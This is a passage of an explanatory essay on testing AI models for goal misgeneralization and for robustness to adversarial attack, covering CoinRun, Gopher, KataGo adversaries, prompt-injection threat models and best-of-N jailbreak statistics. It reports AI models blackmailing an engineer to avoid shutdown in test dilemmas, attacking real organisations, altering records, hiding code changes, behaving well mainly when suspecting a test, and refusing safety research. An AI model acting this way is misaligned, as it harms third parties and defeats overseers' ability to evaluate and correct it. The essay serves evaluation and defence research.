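On one adversarial collection, the method designed to protect against attacks lowered Llama2-13b's accuracy from 77.4% to 58.3%, while the method designed for unfamiliar data raised it to 80.9%. The effects were reversed for Mixtral, whose accuracy rose from 80.2% to 85.5% with the method for attacks and fell to 69.2% with the method for unfamiliar data. Both methods have a language model rewrite or check the text before answering, so their success may depend more on how well the model does this than on the kind of shift.

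It is also hard to find data that a language model wasn't trained on. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) points out that ChatGPT's training data may have included all of GLUE, the standard collection of language tests. Yang and colleagues assumed that their reviews and medical cases were not in the training data.

### Superhuman Go programs

The problem of refusals doesn't arise in Go, because a program's task is to win against every opponent. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They kept KataGo fixed and trained another program to beat it by playing against it repeatedly. This adversary won more than 97% of its games at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human.

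Human amateurs could beat the adversary. It beat KataGo by steering the game towards an unusual kind of position, in which KataGo had a large ring-shaped group of stones and did not detect that the group was in danger until it was too late to save it.

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so human opponents are somewhat out-of-distribution for it, yet it plays extremely well against them. Its losses to the adversary show that this kind of natural robustness can coexist with a severe weakness to attack. Ordinary opponents hardly ever create the positions where KataGo is vulnerable, so even a very long series of ordinary games might not reveal the weakness.

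The same strategy also worked against other strong Go programs that the adversary had never trained against, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. The weakness was therefore not specific to one network's weights. One could also describe it as a failure of generalization, because KataGo never learned to judge ring-shaped groups correctly, though it took an attacker to reveal this. The two descriptions are compatible. However, this study focuses on one program's failure, so it doesn't show whether stronger Go programs tend to be more or less exploitable.

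Could the developers fix it by training against the attack? Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences in 2024, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, alternated between training new adversaries and training KataGo against them, and replaced its network with a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped the attacks that were already known, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped group, so the defended programs seem to have learned to handle particular versions of the trap without learning the general principle. (Both studies used versions of KataGo from before 2025, and a current version might do better.)

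Adversarial training had a similar limit in the small language models. Wang, He and colleagues trained three vulnerable models against one elaborate attack, and the average success rate across all their attacks fell from 58% to 10%. The attack used in training completely stopped working, as did several that resembled it. But the conversational attack, which looks quite different, worked almost as often as before.

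## How can a test show that a model has learned the wrong goal?

A test can show that a model has learned the wrong goal by putting it in situations where the intended goal and another goal require different actions, while checking that it still has the skill to pursue either one. Ordinary tests seldom include such situations. Most of the failures described so far were wrong answers or bad moves, but in goal misgeneralization the model remains competent.

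### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) with reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. The agent practised on 100,000 different computer-generated levels, so it couldn't just memorise a route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million steps of practice, the agent reached the coin reliably.

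They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and kept going to the right-hand end. It seemed to have learned the proxy goal "move right", an unintended goal that earned the same reward as the intended one during training. The result was consistent across several training runs.

Counting coins is a poor way to detect this, because an agent heading right will often run into the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch a coin that it couldn't see. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), gives exact figures: the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Suppose the agent went for the coin in a share $s$ of the levels, always successfully, and otherwise got it at the baseline rate. Then

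$$0.5913 = s + (1-s)\times 0.555$$

which gives an $s$ of about 8%. Even that may be too high, since the replication suggests that the extra 3.63 points could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Anyone who saw only the 59% might think that the agent had half learned the intended goal.

The agent's proxy might have been reaching the end wall rather than moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates how much reward is still to come, had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

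Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, and more randomisation helped further. Randomisation worked less well in a maze game where, during training, a mouse had always found its cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region around that corner, the mouse still relied on the location, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

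### A question about the number 6

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found a comparable failure in Gopher, a long-outdated language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the unknown values in an expression such as x + y − 3, then evaluates it. Every example had exactly two unknowns.

Gopher then did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. The prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. But when asked for 6 + 2, which has no variables, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user told it that 6 was 6. Its arithmetic was correct, and its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

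Shah and colleagues use "goal" in a weak sense that can include a habit picked up from ten examples. It requires only that we can describe the behaviour as doing some task well, not that the model represents the goal internally or wants anything.

### Competence and goal

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes splitting robustness into two properties. In a new situation, a system can keep or lose its competence, and it can separately keep or lose the intended goal.

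Another example from Shah and colleagues shows both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert program that knew the order. When they turned its view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a program that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could see the penalties.

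More competence therefore made the outcome worse. Mikulik concludes more generally that we might prefer a system that gets confused in new situations to one that stays capable but has the wrong goal. For the image classifiers, by contrast, higher accuracy after a shift was always welcome.

Mikulik admits that there is no obvious way to measure a model's capabilities and its goal separately. The agent stuck near the edge, for example, could be described as competently pursuing the goal of staying there. In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, one reader argues that behaviour can't settle such cases without further assumptions, but that people often can, for example by experimenting with prompts or a little extra training. Shah and colleagues build this into their definition of capability, under which a model is capable of a task if a small adjustment is enough to make it do the task well.

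Langosco and colleagues tried a statistical check in a 20 by 20 grid. They generated several kinds of path and compared two explanations for each: the path heads for some goal, or it follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front. The numbers below are negative log probabilities, so lower means a better explanation.

| Path | Heads for a goal | Follows a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |
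| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 |
| Wanders until it meets the old route | 72 | 69 |

The path to the old location looks just as goal-directed as the successful one, while the wandering path doesn't. The method worked on these simple paths, but Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

### Why accuracy on the line gives no assurance

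An excellent ID score doesn't show that an agent has learned the right goal, even though ID accuracy often predicts OOD accuracy well. The argument below rests on definitions, not on a measured result.

Write $J(\pi, P)$ for the average intended reward that a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, collects in situations drawn from the training distribution $P$. If seeking the coin and moving right earn the same reward in training, then

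$$J(\pi_{\text{coin}}, P) = J(\pi_{\text{right}}, P)$$

No in-distribution (ID) score can distinguish the two policies, so a line that predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) scores from ID scores gives both the same prediction. If the policies collect different rewards after the shift, that prediction must be wrong for at least one of them.

A perfect line could even appear when every agent has the wrong goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent that ignores the coin still touches it in 60% of the levels that it completes:

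| Levels completed | Score with coin at the end (ID) | Score with coin moved, if the agent moves right | Score with coin moved, if the agent seeks the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 42% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 48% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 54% | 90% |

If all the agents in a comparison had trained in the usual way, they would all move right, and their scores would rise together in a straight line from 42% to 54%. The line would correctly show that skill at the game carries over to the new levels, but it would not show which goal the agents had learned.

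Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both under every training distribution. Suppose that under some other distribution, every policy that is best for the unintended goal does very badly on the intended one. They prove that if a training method could produce any agent that is optimal in training, it could then produce one that pursues the unintended goal outside the training distributions.

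The theorem shows that training may produce the wrong policy, but not how often it does. Real training methods favour some policies over others. Langosco and colleagues expect them to favour a proxy when it is simpler to learn than the intended goal or brings more frequent feedback. In CoinRun, training happened to favour "move right".

The problem can go unnoticed even when the ambiguity is not exact. If the coin is out of place in 2% of levels and an agent that ignores it still gets it in about 55% of those levels, ignoring the coin lowers the ID score by less than 1 point. A score measured on 1,000 levels varies by about that much by chance. Yet moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change what the agent learned, so training can respond to differences that would barely show in an average score.

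### Designing a test

A tester needs a list of plausible proxy goals before choosing informative situations. Good candidates are things that never varied in training, things that usually came just before the reward, and things that the people or programs giving the reward could see. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. During training, the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what the user prefers" would have led to practically the same behavior.

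No list of the wrong goals a model might learn can be complete. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers what it would mean for a mouse to have the goal of eating a piece of cheese. The mouse might want any cheese or only a certain kind, and it might want it later or only now. Each possibility is a slightly different goal, and there is no end to such distinctions. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned reward for opening chests but learned to collect keys. A careful tester might have foreseen that, but it would have been much harder to foresee that an agent would sometimes spend the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. A good result therefore rules out only the proxies that the test covered.

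The tester then builds distinguishing situations, in which the intended goal and a proxy call for different actions. In CoinRun they would look like this:

| Situation | Agent seeks the coin | Agent seeks the end wall | Agent moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin |
| Coin moved | Goes to the coin | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall |
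| Coin moved, permeable wall | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall |

Only the bottom row separates all three goals. It helps to change one thing at a time and keep the rest of the level familiar, so that a failure is unlikely to come from lost competence. It also helps to put the coin where an agent heading right won't touch it. A program can search for such situations, for instance by using minimax regret to find those where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

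Scoring the intended goal alone isn't enough, because a low score could mean a wrong goal or plain failure. The tester should also score each run by how well it achieves the proxy:

| | High proxy score | Low proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| High intended score | The situation doesn't separate the goals | Evidence for the intended goal |
| Low intended score | Evidence for the proxy goal | Lost competence, or a goal missing from the list |

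A separate competence check helps with the bottom right cell. Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent died or got stuck in levels with the coin in its usual place. For a language model, the check could be an explicit instruction to do the intended task. If Gopher adds 6 and 2 when told to answer without asking questions, weak arithmetic didn't cause its odd question.

Test results can also fall between "right goal" and "wrong goal". Shah and colleagues trained agents in a game where shields protect against monsters and only apples earn reward. Monsters were nearly always present in the short training games, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In longer games, the agents still collected too many shields after the monsters had gone, though they didn't ignore the apples. It is better to report rates, because a verdict of "right goal" or "wrong goal" would have hidden this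 mixed behavior.

Both kinds of scoring work only if the tester knows what the intended goal requires. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model might learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code is correct. The two goals lead to different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the engineer can't score those cases. A tester could plant such faults, but only the kinds that somebody knows how to create.

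The tester also has to know what the training rewarded. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a shop. It seems to have learned to be informative without learning the intended limit on harm. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice, in which case the model learned what the training rewarded. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

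Results should be reported separately for each type of situation. If 20 of 1,000 test levels are distinguishing ones, an agent that fails all 20 can still score 98% overall. In the same way, the overall upward trend hid a downward trend among most of the chest X-rays.

Finally, the tester should repeat the training, since chance can decide which of two equally rewarded goals an agent learns. If ten independent runs all produce the intended goal, the true rate of runs that produce the wrong one could still be as high as 26% (at that rate, ten clean runs in a row would happen 5% of the time). Repeated runs measure the reliability of the training method, so a developer about to release a particular model also needs to test that model in many situations where the two goals lead to different behavior.

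### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train modern systems in several stages, and a goal from an early stage may survive the later ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and the other 96 had a second stage with a new target.

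Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, running each pair 100 times. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. Training had not rewarded any particular choice between two objects, so the agents might have behaved erratically.

To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, using the Elo formula from chess ratings:

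$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

An object with a score 400 points above another should win about 91% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores picked the object that the agent chose more often in 89.73% of pairs. (This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had also trained with a distracting object in the maze.)

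That result shows that an agent's choices can be predicted from its other choices. Predicting them from its training history is harder but more useful, because a developer could do it before running any tests. Brown and Young's model for predicting choices from training history got the direction right in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% when they ignored the outcome in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures are for agents used to fit the model, but its error on held-out agents was nearly the same.

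Goals from the first stage of training persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two targets shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the preference for the new feature was weaker. For example, an agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross preferred red objects, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained on the red cross alone. When Brown and Young's model left out the first stage, its accuracy fell from 87.71% to 77.28%.

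Most of these agents relied more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The preference evidently depends on the objects and the network, so a tester shouldn't assume that agents will always follow the same kind of proxy.

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and all the agents used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze. This setup is very different from a language model with many training stages. Still, the results suggest that any list of proxy goals should include the targets of earlier training stages.

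### Training on the test

If 2% of unusual levels can fix CoinRun, why not train language models on the situations that they fail? Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma with a tempting and unethical way to achieve its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, various kinds of extra training and measured how often it took the bait in three such tests:

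| Extra training | Took the bait |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own, with 1/28 as much text | about 1% |

The last two rows have the same test score, but the training behind them didn't generalize equally well to other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. The model trained on giving advice had the best overall result on that audit, although every dilemma in its training data was one that a user faced.

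The same pattern appeared in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas.

Another method carried over. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in further experiments the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

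A low misalignment score is much better evidence that a model has learned the right goal when its training looked nothing like the test. If the two were similar, the model may have learned only to recognise that kind of dilemma, a proxy goal created by the training meant to correct it. Testers need to keep whole kinds of situation out of training, since new examples of a familiar kind won't reveal the proxy. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

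Their audit has limits too, and they say it can't rule out that a model would cause harm in untested situations. In a later post, Anthropic reports that after the blackmail problem had largely gone away, exploring simulated workplaces revealed new failures, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

Some outcomes fit neither the intended goal nor the proxy. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to take part in the research. A test that counted only sabotage would have scored those refusals as passes.

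### When the test is the unusual situation

All of these tests take place in made-up settings, so moving from a test to the real world is itself a distribution shift. In 2026, several models made that move by accident.

In July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were told to break into a practice target in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In the simulation, the goals "break into the practice target" and "break into whatever seems to be the target" call for the same actions. Once the models could reach real systems, the two goals could call for different actions, which made the test a distinguishing situation.

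A model might fail here because it mistakes a real system for a simulated one, or because it carries on regardless. In its September assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. Anthropic most wanted models to recognise a real target and stop unprompted, but this was the exception. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated incidents.

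The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was different because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a July test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October, UK AISI published an investigation in which it replayed the scenario with Claude Mythos 5. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. Yet when the testers asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

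This suggests that the model had the relevant knowledge, so the fault is more likely in its goal than in its competence. But the replay was also a test, and a model can treat the statement "this person is real" as part of the story. The original tasks were also unusual. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying that an error left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods, and that the institute hadn't known it needed to tell the models explicitly not to deceive people.

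Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement could be real, or the models could be behaving better because they suspect a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs, its measured rate is 2%, but its rate in real use could still be 10%.

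Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that mistakes a real network for an exercise may attack more readily, because attacking is the right thing to do in an exercise. Testers should therefore report results separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion, and vary how real the situation seems. Neither is foolproof, because a model may not mention its suspicion, and the situations that make it suspicious may differ from the rest in other ways.

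In the worst case, a model behaves well only when it classifies the situation as a test. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has an unintended goal and can predict that its developers will shut it down if it acts badly. In training, it behaves exactly like a model with the intended goal. This is the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues define. The two goals are "behave well" and "behave well when tested", and only situations that the model classifies as real can distinguish them.

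Shah and colleagues suggest looking inside the model for signs that it represents its behaviour as unwanted, and monitoring it after release. Monitoring needs a lot of data when failures are rare. At a rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, another 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of including one.

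## How should a test against deliberate manipulation be designed?

A test against deliberate manipulation should use attacks built for the particular model and report how much effort those attacks took. A pass alone means little, because a real attacker can look for the model's weakest point and keep trying.

### Who is attacking, and with what?

The tester first needs a threat model that specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without one, a robustness claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could change the model's weights.

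Suppose a company wants to test an assistant that reads a user's email. An outsider might hide instructions in a message in the hope that the assistant will obey them, which security researchers call prompt injection or agent hijacking. The threat model could be:

| Question | Answer for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Who is the attacker, and what do they want? | An outsider who wants a private file |
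| What can they see? | How the defence works and any replies they get, but not the model's weights |
| What can they change? | The emails they send, but not the user's instructions |
| How many attempts do they have? | 100 emails, after which the mail system blocks them |
| What counts as success? | The file reaches an outside address |

A different answer to any of these questions can change the result greatly. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With extra safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

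Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and hard to extract. Keeping a model's weights private probably helps, but attackers can still build attacks on another model and reuse them. In *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), attacks built this way succeeded on 15% of harmful requests to the model Qwen3-8B.

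The tester should also define success before the test starts. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and that Anthropic replied it wasn't a real one. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggests turning a company's policies into requirements. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, and the requirement states which attackers it covers.

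### Why the attack has to adapt

Around 2017, almost everyone who proposed a defence for image classifiers tested it only against fixed or fairly weak attacks, and other researchers soon broke the defences with stronger ones. Carlini and colleagues explain that an existing attack is a poor test of a new defence because its makers tuned it against older defences, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, a defence can hide the information that the attack uses to find errors without removing the errors.

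An adaptive attack is designed against the specific model or defence being tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also requires the attacker to design the attack after the defence is complete, and to design a new one if the defence changes.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, but these tests could still overestimate robustness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The original tests had often reused attacks that beat an earlier defence, without much thought about the new one. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were simpler than those in the original tests and needed no new techniques. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so they conclude that this kind of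 test can't be fully automated.

The same thing happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks beat 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

How large is the gap in a typical test? In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average for one small model, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. The gap was 11.5 points for a second model. (Adaptive attacks are expensive to run, so the comparison relied on 40 vulnerable cases per model, and the gap may be different on ordinary cases.)

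CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a much larger gap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with UK AISI to attack a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the model 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The testers developed their attacks on one set of tasks and measured success on another, so the 81% isn't just the result of fitting attacks to a few particular tasks.

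When an adaptive attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be faulty. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that giving the attacker a larger budget never lowers the attack's success rate, and that the same attack works on a similar model without the defence. If either check fails, the test provides little evidence about the defence.

They also recommend counting a test item as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. Suppose attack A succeeds on 40 of 100 requests and attack B on 30, with 20 in common. A tester who reports only attack A will give a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on 50%.

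### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failures. The failure rate $p$ might still be above zero. The highest rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one at which a clean run would happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.1\%$$

This may be good enough for a model that meets each user's question once. But if the failure rate really is 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

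$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Neither number covers an attacker who learns from each attempt. A lock with three dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 1,000 settings, one of which opens it. A thief who spins the dials at random has a 0.1% chance of opening it on each try and a 63% chance over 1,000 tries. A thief who writes down the settings that failed is certain to open it within 1,000 tries. If the thief can feel when a single dial is in the right place, 30 tries are enough. Testing the lock with random settings would give the same estimate of its failure rate in all three cases.

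Random trials are also unlikely to find very rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas someone searching for it might find it.

The calculation also assumes that the 3,000 prompts are independent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Variants of one prompt are much weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts.

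### Some requests are harder to unlock than others

The average success rate for a single attempt isn't enough to predict what happens after many attempts, because a model's defenses may be much stronger for some requests than for others. The first two rows of the table below are invented and have the same average single-attempt rate. The last row comes from a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

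| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request gives way 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Half give way 10% of the time, half never | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |

The measured figures are much closer to the second row than the first. Someone who assumed one shared rate would have overestimated the success rate at 100 attempts by more than 35 percentage points, but underestimated the danger for the weakest requests.

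Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. They assume that each request has its own success probability and that these probabilities follow a flexible curve called a beta distribution. If $S(n)$ is the share of requests broken within $n$ attempts, then for a larger number $N$

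$$1-S(N) \approx \big(1-S(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is smaller when more requests are very hard to break, and a smaller $\alpha$ means the success rate rises more slowly with additional attempts. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of unbroken cases fell from 66.4% at 10 attempts to 37% at 100, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.25. If that trend continued, roughly 79% would be broken by 1,000 attempts. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, and like the lock calculation, it doesn't account for attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

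Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts increases. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another with a single attempt but more successful by the 15th. A tester who allowed only one attempt would have wrongly concluded that the other attack was the greater threat.

An ambiguous definition of success can also distort these figures. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that "success in $N$ attempts" may mean at least one success or success every time. With a 50% chance of success per attempt, the probability over ten attempts is 99.9% for at least one success and 0.1% for success every time. At least one success is usually the right measure for a safety test, because an attacker may need only one harmful answer.

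The test also needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether an answer was harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent. After 100 attempts at each request, it will have flagged at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. Testers should therefore check apparent attack successes in any test that allows many attempts.

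### Measuring success against effort

The number of attempts is a crude measure of effort, since one attempt can take far more computation than another. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured how attack success changes with the amount of computation that the attacker and the defender each use. It tested models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Six of the seven tasks were yes-or-no classifications, such as whether an email is spam, and the other was refusing harmful questions.

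In one test of spam filters, an attack counted as successful only if the model had answered correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. This prevents a model's ordinary mistakes from looking like a lack of robustness. Testing spam filters also avoids most of the trouble with jailbreak tests, because a spam filter can't pass by refusing to answer.

Without safety training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. The attacker's computation had a much more regular effect than model size. Across models, sizes and attacks, success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, with no obvious point at which adding more stopped helping.

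Adversarial training reduced attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5%. For Pythia on spam, an attack that used a millionth of the computation of the model's original training succeeded about 50% of the time before adversarial training and less than 10% afterwards. But success still rose smoothly as attacks used more computation, so adversarial training increased the computation an attack needed without ruling attacks out.

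Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round required more. They also resisted attacks better when the attacker's text appeared in a slightly different part of the prompt than it had in training. No model resisted reliably when the text appeared somewhere very different. Image classifiers in OODRobustBench similarly did worse against unforeseen attacks.

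To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. With both on logarithmic scales, the results lie near a line with slope $s$, which means that

$$\text{attack computation} \propto (\text{defence computation})^{s}$$

If the slope $s$ were 1, doubling the defence would force the attacker to double the attack. The measured slopes were all below 1, so the attacker could keep up with a proportionally smaller increase. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, a defender would have to increase the defence 100-fold to force a 10-fold increase in the attack.

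The outlook for defenders is better if models keep growing, since attacks on larger models required more computation for the same defensive effort. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less computation than attack if this trend continues, but that extrapolates a long way from small classifiers and one kind of defence. The slope also describes only how the required computation grows, not how much each side needs in total. A defender trains the model once, while the attacks in this experiment had to start again for each new text, so defence might be practical even with a slope below 1.

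Because attack success rises smoothly with effort, a single percentage depends as much on where the tester stopped as on the model. A test should report a curve of success against effort. Carlini and colleagues had already asked for such curves for image models, with the size of the permitted change on the horizontal axis.

Ehghaghi and colleagues use computation instead, and summarise each curve by the amount needed for an attack to succeed on half of the requests. They compare this to the "work factor" in computer security, the effort required to break a system. For an attack that uses little computation, this amount was 2.8 times as high for the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested as for the smallest. With up to ten steps per request, the attack's success rates were much closer, at 94% for the largest model and 99% for the smallest.

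Some of that difference may arise because larger models take more computation to run, rather than because they resist attacks better. An attack that uses the model's weights needed 20 times as much computation to break half of the requests on the largest model as on the smallest, but the largest also has 14 times as many parameters. Howe and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing the attacker's computation by the computation used in the model's original training.

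Each curve also applies to only one kind of attack. Extra safety training for the model Qwen3-4B reduced one attack's success rate within ten steps from 98% to 75% but raised another's from 36% to 67%. A tester who used only the first attack would have reported a clear improvement.

### How this differs from testing for a wrong goal

Both kinds of test look for behaviour that ordinary accuracy would miss, but the tester has to make different choices:

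| | Test for a wrong goal | Test against manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the inputs? | The tester, from a list of plausible proxy goals | An attacker who has studied the model |
| What does the tester average? | Behaviour within each kind of distinguishing situation | The best attack on each request, at a stated effort |
| When does the test set go stale? | When training includes similar situations | When the model, the defence or the known attacks change |
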